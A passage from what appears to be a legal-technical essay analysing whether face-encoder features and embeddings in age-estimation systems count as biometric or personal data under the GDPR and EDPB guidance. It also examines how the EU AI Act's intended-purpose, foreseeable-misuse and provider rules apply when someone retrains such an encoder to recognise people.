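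Marshalkin describes two further approaches from American law. In a 2023 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, covered data from which it would be "reasonably possible to identify the person" they came from. This is a capability test, so nobody has to intend to identify the person. It seems easier to meet than the ICO's test, since "reasonably possible" does not require much accuracy.

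Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), from 2008, covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" and excludes photographs, so the test is whether a company extracted the geometry of the face, regardless of its purpose or how well the geometry identifies anyone. Damages run from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. It is debatable whether an encoder's features are a scan of face geometry, because the network does not explicitly measure the distance between the eyes, but its features may well depend on it.

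### The AI Act's broader definition

Article 3(34) of the AI Act defines biometric data, such as facial images and fingerprints, as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This definition repeats most of the GDPR's but leaves out the words "allow or confirm the unique identification".

The Act's definition of biometric data deliberately omits the requirement that the data identify a person, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act also regulates systems that use biometric data to sort people into categories or infer their emotions without identifying anyone, and a definition limited to identifying data could have left these systems out. Under the draft guidelines, software that infers emotions from facial expressions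 or typing patterns uses biometric data, but software that follows a person in a red scarf does not, because it tracks the clothing.

By the same reasoning, an age estimator that analyses a face appears to use biometric data under the AI Act, however poorly its features distinguish people. This would apply to SSR-Net, which performed close to chance, as well as to Sumsub's estimator. Recital 14 leaves some room for argument, because it links the Act's term to the GDPR's definition. But if the Commission is right, the face verification benchmarks that Marshalkin used cannot settle whether an age estimator uses biometric data under the Act, even though Marshalkin presents high-risk classification under the Act as one of the stakes.

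This does not make every age estimator high-risk. According to the European Commission, software that categorises people by biometric data is high-risk if its provider intends it to sort them by sensitive or protected attributes. The Commission refers to the list in Article 9 of the GDPR, which does not include age.

### Whether the argument "proves too much"

Under Recital 51, a photograph is not biometric data merely because somebody could run it through a face recogniser, and no regulator has taken the opposite view. The argument that an age estimator's features are biometric data because somebody could train a new head on them would make photographs biometric data too. Marshalkin concludes that this objection "proves too much", and that the right question is whether technical processing has turned the information into a form that enables identification.

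The comparison is imperfect because features are the output of specific technical processing, which a photograph at the till has not yet undergone. The ICO gives an example of such processing that is very similar to an encoder, in which an algorithm extracts information from a biometric sample and transforms it into a template. Features therefore meet a condition that an unprocessed photograph does not, and a regulator could classify some features as biometric data without classifying photographs the same way.

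Marshalkin could reply that not just any processing will do. Shrinking a photograph to a thumbnail is technical processing, but it does not make the photograph biometric data. Recital 51 refers to technical means that allow identification, and an age estimator's encoder was not built for that. It also cannot add anything about identity that was not already in the picture. If $y$ is the person's identity, $x$ the photograph and $E(x)$ its features, a standard result in information theory gives

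$$I(y; E(x)) \le I(y; x)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The features reveal at most as much about identity as the photograph, and usually less. If "allow" in Article 4(14) covered everything that someone could achieve with further work, photographs would meet the capability test more easily than the features do.

This reply is convincing for features that become useful for identification only after someone trains a new head. The open-weights age and gender network, for instance, missed most true matches on the easiest benchmark until Marshalkin added a head trained on about 360,000 labelled people. It is reasonable to say that the new recogniser, not the original features, allows the identification.

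It is less convincing for Sumsub's age estimator, which missed only 27% on that benchmark at a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, with no new head. Comparing the raw pixels of two photographs by cosine score would usually fail as soon as the lighting or the angle of the face changed. So although the encoder removed information, it also arranged what was left as a template does, so that pictures of the same person tend to lie close together.

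For features like these, the dispute is about how accurate the identification has to be. At a false match rate of 0.01%, Sumsub's untrained features missed 64% of true matches, which may well not meet the ICO's "with accuracy" standard. But Article 4(14) doesn't specify an error rate. Marshalkin uses the standards for border control and login devices instead, but a court might reasonably read "allow" as requiring much less accuracy.

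The argument therefore shows that features are not biometric data merely because somebody could train a recogniser on them, but they could still be biometric data if they already group photographs by person.

### Features that exist for milliseconds

Marshalkin also argues, on grounds that do not depend on accuracy, that regulators should treat an age estimator that discards its features at once differently from a search engine like Clearview's that stores them. As a practical test, Marshalkin suggests checking what data leave each stage of the system. If one stage passes features to another, or to a database, an auditor can find that flow even when the customer sees only an age.

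The definition in Article 4(14) has no minimum duration, and the ICO states that biometric data include information produced by the relevant technical processes "regardless of how long it exists for". The EDPB takes a similar view in its guidelines on video devices. In one example, a shop uses facial recognition to show personalised advertisements to customers who have agreed. The camera also creates templates of passers-by who have not agreed, and the EDPB considers this unlawful even if the shop deletes those templates as quickly as it can.

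The shop in that example is trying to recognise people, so the example shows only that quick deletion is no defence for a system that identifies people. It does not settle whether a system that never tries to identify anyone, such as an age estimator, needs a defence.

The paper's closing advice is also in some tension with its earlier argument. Marshalkin first argues that a system's purpose is largely irrelevant to the harm if the system can identify people, and then tests whether age estimators can. The paper ends by advising regulators to look at what a system stores and does, rather than at what its features could theoretically do. But storage does not affect how well features distinguish people, so whether they are good enough to count as biometric data does not depend on whether they exist for milliseconds or are kept for a year.

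Storage still matters a great deal for risk, because nobody can steal or search features that no longer exist. Regulators therefore have good reason to worry less about a system that discards its features, even if distinguishing between stored and discarded features is a poor reading of the definition.

Marshalkin's criterion might be stricter than Article 9 in some cases. Suppose a vendor keeps embeddings for six months to find out why its age estimates are wrong for some customers. The vendor has no plan to identify anyone, so the purpose test is not met and Article 9 does not apply. Under Marshalkin's criterion, the stored embeddings would be the kind of data flow that an auditor should look for.

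### Who can identify the person behind an embedding

Embeddings that are not biometric data can still be personal data, and the GDPR's ordinary rules then apply to them. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, open to public comment from 8 July to 30 October 2026, explain how to tell whether data is personal.

Under the draft, information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. For the EDPB, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. If only one person on a street is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them. The EDPB also treats people as identified or identifiable when an advertising company recognises them across several websites by a code derived from their devices, even though the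 company never learns who they are.

A shop that used embeddings to recognise that a customer from Tuesday had come back on Friday would be doing much the same. The employer with a list of 30 staff members could also count as able to identify someone, because the test for personal data takes context into account. The ICO ignores this context when deciding whether data are biometric, so the same embedding could be personal data without being biometric data.

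Whether someone is identifiable also depends on who holds the information. The privacy lawyer Chatzitheodorou calls this a "recipient-specific approach" in *It's all 'relative'* (2026).

The holder's own means of identifying people count, as do any it could reasonably obtain from others. The EDPB disregards a method of identification only if it is unlikely to be used in practice, for instance because it is impossible, illegal or takes disproportionate effort.

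Several of the draft's details matter for embeddings. The EDPB warns against relying on a holder's lack of motivation, because motives change and are hard to prove. A promise in a contract not to identify anyone does not count as a legal prohibition. Rogue employees and cybercriminals can be relevant holders too, and illegal methods count where there is evidence of a concrete risk that somebody will use them. Applied to a file with one face embedding per visitor, the draft would probably give these answers:

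| Holder of the file | What the holder can do | Personal data for that holder? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop, which also has the encoder | Search the file with a photograph | Yes |
| An analytics firm without the encoder | Link visits by the same customer | Yes, if it can treat the customer differently |
| An archive that cannot obtain the encoder or link the records to anything | Very little | Perhaps not |
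| A thief who has also stolen the encoder | Search the file with a photograph | Yes |

The archive's position could easily change. If the archive is reasonably likely to pass the file to somebody who may have the means to identify the visitors, the EDPB would treat the data as personal for the archive too. Technical progress can have the same effect. Rubab and colleagues' method of translating one network's embeddings into another's might remove the need for the original encoder. For reasons like this, the EDPB recommends that holders periodically reassess anonymity.

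The draft also contains three technical criteria. Data are safely anonymous if no record is unique, if nobody can link the records to other data about the same people, and if nobody can draw specific and meaningful inferences about an individual from them. A file of embeddings would normally fail the first criterion, since two people will almost never have exactly the same 512 numbers. The holder must then examine whether the unique records make anyone identifiable, because failing a criterion does not by itself make the data personal.

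Chatzitheodorou describes a harder case, in which a hospital removes patients' names from their genomes and sends the genomes to a research institute. A patient may still be identifiable through a relative's genetic information, which neither organisation holds. Faces raise a simpler version of this problem, because photographs of many people are already online.

### The Court's ruling in EDPS v SRB

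The approach of judging data from the holder's perspective draws on EDPS v SRB, a September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU. The case was between the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS) and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB argued that information it had passed on was anonymous for the recipient, so it had not needed to tell the people concerned about that recipient.

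The EDPB explains that the Court rejected this conclusion. The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so the test is whether the data are personal for that organisation at that time. The SRB had to name the recipient because the data were personal for the SRB, regardless of what the recipient could do with them. The EDPB also cites the ruling for the broader point that information can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another.

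A shop that sent its embeddings to an outside firm would be in a similar position to the SRB. If the shop could identify its customers when it collected the data, it would have to tell them about the firm, even if the firm could not identify anyone. In that case, the firm might hold anonymous information, to which the GDPR would not apply. If the firm later obtained the encoder, the embeddings would become personal data for the firm, and the customers might have no way of knowing.

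### The proposal to change the definition

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR itself so that whether information is personal data depends on who holds it. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates to 19 November 2025. Under the wording reproduced by the National Law Review, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else can.

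Much of this resembles the EDPB's draft, except on transfers. Under the Commission's proposal, information would not become personal for its current holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone, whereas under the EDPB's draft it can if a transfer to such a recipient is likely. The archive in the table would therefore be less likely to count as personal data under the Commission's wording.

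The proposal has met strong opposition. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor criticised the new definition in a joint opinion (Kaufmann, 2026, *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus*). A compromise text circulated among national governments in February dropped it, according to the IAPP (2026, *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). In July, Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, said the reform should not change the existing definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*).

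The governments settled their joint position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. The governments will next negotiate with the Parliament. The Commission's wording could still return in some form, but that seems unlikely because both the governments and the Parliament's drafter oppose it.

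### When a model counts as anonymous

Weights are harder to classify than embeddings because they contain no separate record for each person. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) examined when a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It found that information about people in the training data can remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters even if the developer never intended the model to reveal it. Authorities therefore have to assess each model individually.

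Under the EDPB's opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about any person in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, whether deliberately or by accident. When assessing this likelihood, authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

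Whether a model's weights count as personal data depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A model that only employees can use is exposed to fewer kinds of attack than one with published weights, which anyone can attack. The EDPB therefore says that authorities may require different levels of testing for the two. It lists attacks that a developer might test against, such as membership inference and reconstruction of the training data. Passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If the developer's documents do not show that its measures were effective, an authority may conclude that the developer has breached its duty of accountability.

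An age estimator could fail this assessment. Liew and Takahashi's attack ranked members of a face network's training set above outsiders up to 71% of the time, and an authority might not consider that insignificant.

The opinion covers only models trained on personal data, so an age estimator trained entirely on computer-generated faces would fall outside it. The EDPB also chose not to analyse the rules on special categories of data or the compatibility of purposes, although it noted that both may be important for AI models.

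### Why anonymous weights can still identify strangers

In its opinion, the EDPB notes that developers often design models to draw conclusions about people other than those in the training data. This point is central to the function creep objection, but the EDPB then turns to whether information about the people in the training data can be recovered. It tells authorities to consider unintended reuse of a model only insofar as that reuse might reveal personal data from the training set.

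The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation use a thought experiment to show why a stranger does not affect the result. Let $D$ be the original data and $A(D)$ whatever somebody produced from them, which for a neural network would be the weights. Remove one person's records from $D$ to get $D'$, and produce $A(D')$ in the same way. If an inference about that person works equally well from $A(D)$ and $A(D')$, it does not rely on that person's data and does not make $A(D)$ personal data about them.

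Now take a customer whose photograph was never in the training set. There is nothing to remove, so

$$D' = D \quad\Rightarrow\quad A(D') = A(D)$$

if we ignore the randomness in training. Any inference about this customer works equally well from both, because they are the same model. It makes no difference how good the model is. Even a perfect face recogniser would pass this test for every person who was not in its training data.

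In an example from the EDPB, a bank learns from an anonymous set of old loans that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and uses this to assess a new applicant. The conclusion about the applicant is personal data, but the old loan data do not become personal data about them. Likewise, when somebody uses an encoder to put a name to a stranger's face, the name is personal data about the stranger, but the weights are not.

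Arguing that the weights relate to everyone they might be used to identify would not avoid this result. Under the draft, information about an object can relate to a person through its effect on them, as when location data collected to plan taxi routes also reveal when the drivers take their breaks. Being recognised by a camera affects a person too, but the weights describe nothing about the stranger being recognised, whereas the taxi data describe where particular drivers were. The argument proves too much, because if a possible effect were enough, a credit scoring formula would be personal data about everyone who might one day apply for a loan, and each of them could ask for access to it.

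The proposed change to the GDPR would not affect this. The current definition and the Commission's wording both require information that relates to a natural person, and they differ only on who must be able to identify that person.

The GDPR protects a stranger once somebody runs their photograph through the encoder. The photograph and the resulting match are personal data, and because the purpose is identification, Article 9 applies if the features can identify people. These definitions do not cover the period before that, when somebody holds weights that could identify strangers but has not yet processed anyone's face. A developer could carry out every attack on the EDPB's list without measuring how well its encoder recognises people who were not in its training data.

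## What the AI Act requires about intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The GDPR hardly affects someone who holds weights that could identify strangers but has not yet processed anyone's face. The AI Act might fill that gap because it regulates AI systems as products, before a camera films any customers. Its duties also do not depend on whether the weights contain personal data. Marshalkin relies on this when writing that the Act "addresses" the danger of retraining through its rules on reasonably foreseeable misuse.

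Under the Act, a provider first classifies its system, mostly by intended purpose, and has to consider foreseeable misuse only if the system is high-risk. The rules that Marshalkin cites therefore do not apply to the provider of an age estimator that is not high-risk.

### How the intended purpose decides the class

According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act has four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and systems with little or no risk, which it leaves unregulated. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas such as biometrics, employment and border control. An age estimator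 could qualify as high-risk only through Annex III.

Article 3(12) of the Act, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions* page, defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The purpose is therefore documented, and a provider cannot state one purpose in its brochure and another in its manual. But the provider writes all of these documents, so it has a good deal of control over how its system is classified.

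The European Commission says in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose does not include a use listed there. The provider makes this assessment before putting the system on the market. The assessment does not depend on whether anybody goes on to use the system, whether a human checks the results, or how well the system's features separate one face from another.

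### What counts as remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification is the Annex III entry closest to a retrained encoder. Under Article 3(41), such a system is intended to identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. An age estimator and its encoder have neither this purpose nor such a database, however good the encoder might be at telling people apart.

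The Annex III entry for remote biometric identification also depends on intended purpose, although the European Commission notes that it lacks the words "intended to be used", which appear in most other entries. Somebody could argue from this omission that the ability to identify people is enough, but the argument is weak because the definition itself refers to purpose. Recital 17, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 17* page, calls the definition functional but describes a system "intended for the identification of natural persons", whatever technology it uses. A retrained age estimator would therefore count just as much as a purpose-built face recogniser, but only once somebody intended it to identify people.

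The rest of the definition is fairly easy to meet. Under the European Commission's draft, the database may contain only one person, so comparing a single photograph of a suspect with hours of camera footage can be enough. The place need not be public either, and one example of a high-risk system identifies a suspected burglar from a camera on private property. People are actively involved only if they take part, as passengers do when they walk up to a biometric ticket gate. Telling them about the system is not enough. Surveillance cameras on the ceiling of the same station would be remote.

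Some of the draft's other examples are less reassuring. The Commission considers that a camera checking arrivals at a stadium entrance against a list of banned people is not remote, because people step in front of it to get in. A shop that matched customers at the till against a list of banned customers could make the same argument, but it would be weak if the customers believed that the camera was only checking their age, since the draft expects people to present themselves consciously. The argument might succeed for an openly announced check at the door, and the shop's system would then fall outside this entry even though its whole purpose was to recognise people.

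It is also unclear whether counting repeat visits is remote biometric identification. The draft does not treat police software as such if it only groups the faces in footage from one crime scene, without matching anyone against an outside database. A shop that used embeddings to link a customer's visits on different days might claim to be doing much the same, but a file of visitors that grows every day looks more like a reference database than footage from a single crime scene does. The EDPB treats matching a customer across visits as unique identification under the GDPR, so the AI Act and the GDPR could classify the same system differently.

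A later search through stored embeddings is a clearer case, because the customers take no part in it and the searcher compares their faces with a photograph of the person sought. The Act calls this post-remote identification because the comparison takes place long after the camera captured the data.

### When sales material widens the purpose

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that does not accord with the intended purpose but that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The European Commission points out in paragraph 10 of the draft that misuse is outside the intended purpose by definition. This seems to mean that a provider can keep any inconvenient use out of the classification by ruling it out in the manual.

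Under paragraph 12, however, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable "given the system's functionalities and capabilities". Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it.

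Suppose a company sells an image-embedding service for any kind of visual matching, and its documents do not mention faces. Published tests show that general-purpose encoders such as CLIP can match many faces without extra training, so it would be hard to call face matching infeasible. Under paragraph 12, the service could well be high-risk. If the company banned face matching in its terms but kept a demonstration that finds one guest in thousands of event photographs, the ban would probably not help. Paragraph 12 comes closest to classifying a system by its capability. However, it applies to AI systems, so it fits a finished embedding service better than downloadable model weights.

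If a company sells an age estimator only for estimating age, and its documents describe no other use, identification is not part of the intended purpose under Article 3(12), even if the model's features would support it. The more clearly the company excludes identification, the more certainly identification counts as misuse. That is sensible if someone must then assess the misuse, but the Act does not require anyone to do so for a system that is not high-risk on other grounds.

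Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission would assess several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A vendor therefore could not split a recogniser into an encoder and a matching head, sell them as separate products, and claim that neither identifies anyone.

The vendor also could not easily rely on the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, one of four exemptions in Article 6(3). Recital 53 gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which is roughly what an encoder does. But the exemption does not cover a component of a larger system that influences decisions in a high-risk use. Authorities can also penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

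None of this applies to a head that an outsider trains. The Commission looks at how the parts are configured and what they are meant to do together, and the vendor of an age estimator has not configured its encoder to work with a head that someone else trains two years later. Paragraph 76 excludes parts that are genuinely separable, are put into service independently and do not contribute to a high-risk purpose.

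### Age estimation under the draft guidelines

Until recently, it was an open question whether age estimators were high-risk. *Facial Age Estimation* (2025) said that they sort people by age, but that it was less clear whether they sort them by "sensitive or protected attributes", the wording in Annex III.

Under the European Commission's draft, they are not, because Article 9 of the GDPR does not list age. The draft's examples include software that keeps minors off gambling sites and software in vending machines that sell tobacco, so a camera that checks the age of customers buying alcohol would almost certainly be treated the same way.

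A system's risk classification can change with its purpose, even if its network and features stay the same. For example, a camera at an EU border crossing that infers travellers' age and gender is not high-risk as a biometric categorisation system. It could become high-risk under the entry for migration and border control if the authorities collect the same estimates to assess the risk that a traveller poses.

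As far as public reports show, the guidelines the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 are still a draft. The compliance company Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded both reported that the consultation would run until 23 July, with adoption by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the answer on age follows closely from the Act's recitals, so it seems unlikely to change.

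An age estimator is a biometric categorisation system, because Recital 16 lists age among the categories. Article 50 requires deployers of such systems to inform the people exposed to them. This would help customers find out whether a camera is estimating their age, but it does not require anyone to consider what else the encoder could do.

### Where the idea of foreseeable misuse comes from

The term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is much older than the AI Act. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 defined it as a use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The standard example is a worker who reaches past a guard to clear a jam because stopping the machine takes too long. The manufacturer knows that people do this, so it must account for it in the design, and a warning in the manual does not excuse a guard that is easy to bypass.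 EU consumer product law similarly requires products to be safe in normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use.

The European Commission describes the AI Act as "product safety-oriented", and the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse resembles the one in machinery law. It changes "readily predictable" human behaviour to "reasonably foreseeable" human behaviour and adds interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The Act also keeps machinery law's order of measures, in which the manufacturer first designs out the danger, then adds protection against what remains, and finally warns the user.

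Product safety law's approach to foreseeable misuse suits a machine better than an encoder. A worker who reaches into a jammed machine is using the product the manufacturer sold, where it was installed, and is usually the person who gets hurt. Someone who copies an encoder and trains a new head on it is building a different product elsewhere, and the people at risk are strangers who may never have been near the original. Product safety law can protect bystanders too, but a manufacturer has far less influence over what happens to a copy than over how a worker reaches into its machine.

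### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Article 9 contains the main duty. The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, describes a risk management process that continues for as long as the system exists. The provider must:

- identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose (point a);
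- estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse (point b);
- evaluate other risks that come to light once the system is on the market (point c);
- adopt measures to address the risks identified under point (a) (point d).

Read literally, the list does not require measures against risks that arise only from misuse. Point (b) covers misuse, but the measures in point (d) only have to address risks from point (a), which covers the intended purpose alone. On that reading, a provider would have to evaluate the danger of someone retraining its encoder but would not have to address it.

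This reading is probably wrong. Paragraph 5 of the same article requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which includes point (b). The first half of Recital 65, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also calls for providers to mitigate risks in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. A recital cannot create a duty by itself, but it can help a court choose between two readings of an article. A provider that wanted to do as little as possible could still argue for this reading.

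Recital 65 also states that mitigating foreseeable misuse "should not require specific additional training" of the system by the provider, although it encourages providers to consider such training. Additional training, like the fine-tuning that removed much of the speaker information from speech features, is one of the most direct ways to make an encoder less useful for identification. An authority could suggest such training but could not easily require it. It could more easily require measures that leave the weights unchanged, such as preventing the system from storing or returning embeddings.

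Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Misuse does not fall outside Article 9 merely because a third party would carry it out. The provider has no influence over a stranger who already has a copy of the weights, but it decides beforehand whether to publish them and whether to store them on a device in the shop or on its own server. It may also be able to choose a smaller network, such as the compact SSR-Net, which remained a poor face recogniser even with a new head.

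The remaining risk has to be "acceptable", which gives a provider its best argument for doing little. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Anyone with a fresh photograph can download a better face recogniser for free, so removing identity information from one more encoder may not make any harm less likely. Article 9 does not settle whether a provider may discount a risk that would exist without its product. If a provider may do so, the risk that someone retrains the encoder to recognise people in new photographs would usually be acceptable. The argument is much weaker for stored embeddings, which an ordinary face recogniser cannot search directly.

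Article 9 requires providers to test that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, against metrics suited to that purpose. No rule specifically requires them to test how well the features identify strangers, but it is hard to see how a provider could evaluate the risk of retraining under point (b) without doing so. Marshalkin's test with a new head would be the obvious example to follow.

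Three other articles add to these duties. Under Article 13, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy and cybersecurity the provider has tested, and any known or foreseeable misuse that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A warning not to keep embeddings could help if a careful deployer reads it, but it is addressed to the deployer, not to a thief or the people on camera.

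Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, partly to limit the risks of foreseeable misuse. A supervisor might notice that a system has started to return names, but nobody is supervising the copy on a private laptop.

Under Article 15(5), high-risk systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try "to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Copying the weights does not alter the system in the shop, which still estimates ages or emotions. But the paragraph also includes confidentiality attacks among the threats that providers must address where appropriate, and stealing a model fits that description reasonably well. The word "unauthorised" excludes a customer who bought the device and anyone who downloaded weights that the provider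 published.

### When the duties start to apply

Nobody has to comply with these articles yet. The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research. Marshalkin's claim that the Act "addresses" the risk is therefore premature even for systems that are clearly high-risk.

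Under the European Commission's draft, the Act would apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 August 2026 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, from 2 December 2027, some deployers will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system.

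Providers also have little technical guidance. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems in 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, European Parliament Research had counted one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so until the others are published, each provider has to work out for itself how far to look for misuse.

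### Whether deliberate retraining is foreseeable misuse

If a system is high-risk and the duties apply, its provider must decide whether someone who deliberately trains a new head is engaging in "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or committing a crime or security breach that falls under Article 15(5).

Article 3(13) does not limit misuse to honest mistakes. Malicious use is also human behaviour, and reusing a model's features to identify people is easy to foresee because Song and Shmatikov described the method in 2019, it needs no rare skills, and the training data are in circulation. The article's reference to interaction with other systems could also cover a head that somebody attaches to the encoder. *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers from the appliedAI Institute, includes use outside the intended purpose "for example by a malicious actor" in the risk assessment. However,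 the guide is not a legal authority, and it mentions the malicious actor as an addition to foreseeable misuse, which could mean that it treats the two as separate.

The structure of the Act favours a narrower view of foreseeable misuse. It has a separate rule for unauthorised third parties, which would be partly redundant if Article 9 already covered every attack. The 2023 Machinery Regulation offers some support for both views. It requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", so EU lawmakers evidently think that malice can be foreseeable. But they covered it in a separate requirement instead of relying on the definition of misuse.

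A more basic objection is that Marshalkin's argument requires the retrained network to be a new system when assessing what the age estimator can do, but the same system when deciding which rules cover it. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a kind of "use of an AI system". If a network with a new head is a new system, as Marshalkin argues, whoever trains the head is not misusing the age estimator, and the framework that is supposed to address the danger does not apply. If the retrained network is still the age estimator in some sense, the framework can apply, but it is then harder to dismiss the network's success at recognising faces as a fact about a different system.

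It probably makes more sense to classify retraining by who does it. An employee of a deployer who trains a head on a product's stored embeddings to recognise regular customers is a typical case of function creep. The product is still in use in its usual place, but for a purpose its provider did not intend, and a provider that stores embeddings should expect this. A thief who breaks into a server and copies the weights fits Article 15(5) better.

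The hardest case is a person who downloads weights that the provider has published. They have permission to hold the weights, so Article 15(5) does not obviously apply, and the reuse is clearly foreseeable. But they may run only part of the network and never the provider's system itself. A court could include this case under Article 9 because of the article's purpose, or exclude it because of the wording. If the person is a stalker acting alone, the rules for deployers do not apply either, since the Act excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition of a deployer.

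### Two systems, step by step

A shop in the EU might use an age camera like the one in Zurich, and a call centre might use software to infer from callers' voices whether they are angry. The European Commission gives the call centre's system as an example of high-risk emotion recognition, and it is high-risk even if nobody intends it to identify the callers.

| Step | Age camera | Emotion recognition in a call centre |
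|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Estimate the age of customers buying alcohol | Infer callers' emotions, for example to pass angry ones to a human agent |
| Does it identify people against a database? | No | No |
| Is it in Annex III? | No, because age is not a protected characteristic | Yes, as emotion recognition |
| Must the provider evaluate foreseeable misuse? | No | Yes, under Article 9 |
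| Must the instructions warn of it? | No | Yes, under Article 13 |
| Must the system resist attackers? | Not under Article 15 | Yes |
| Start of these duties | None | 2 December 2027 |

Identification is only one of the risks that the provider of the call centre's software would have to assess, and perhaps not the first. A manager could easily use the same software on the agents' side of the call. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, so the provider should clearly foresee this use and design against it, for instance by processing only the caller's audio channel.

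The provider would next consider the speech features, which carry a lot of information about identity. The call centre has recordings labelled with account names, and somebody could use these to train a new head that recognises callers who had chosen not to give their names. The provider could discard the features after each call and prevent the system from exporting them. It would have to mention the risk in the instructions and protect the weights against theft. If it concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable, it would need reasons, and an authority could ask to see them.

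Articles 9 to 15 do not require the age camera's provider to do any of this, though the GDPR's security rules may require some of the same precautions for the data it handles. If the shop turned the camera into a recogniser, Article 25 could make the shop a provider with its own duties. Before that happens, the Act does not require the company that trained the encoder to find out whether the encoder can identify people.

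Marshalkin's claim is therefore wrong for age estimators, the product it is meant to defend. From December 2027, the Act will address foreseeable misuse of high-risk systems, though it is not certain that this covers deliberate retraining. The draft guidelines do not class age estimators as high-risk. This saves their makers money, but it also removes the safeguard that Marshalkin cites against function creep.

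The Act's risk classes do not match the danger of identification very closely either. In Marshalkin's study, a new head did not improve the emotion network's ability to recognise faces, but it greatly improved that of Sumsub's age estimator. Yet a company that sold that emotion network to gauge customers' moods would have to evaluate the risk that someone might retrain it to recognise faces, while the maker of the age estimator would not. This is only one small emotion network, and a larger one might do better. Emotion recognition is also in Annex III for other reasons, since the European Commission regards it as intrusive and doubts its scientific basis.

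The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it under certain conditions, so it could in principle add age estimation. That would bring the age camera's provider under Article 9, but not the makers of the ImageNet classifier, which also became much better at recognising faces once Marshalkin gave it a new head.

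## Who is responsible once someone retrains the model

An encoder can have several owners or users before anyone uses it to identify people. A research lab might publish it, a company might add an age-estimation head and sell it in a camera for shop tills, and a shop might install the camera. An employee, a contractor or a burglar might then train a new head that recognises faces. Most of the AI Act's duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. This chain has no such provider before the new head is trained, and Article 25 determines who becomes one.

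### Whoever changes the purpose becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this covers distributors, importers, deployers and any "other third-party". A shop that retrained its age camera to look for faces on a list would therefore have roughly the same duties as a company selling face recognition. These include risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements.

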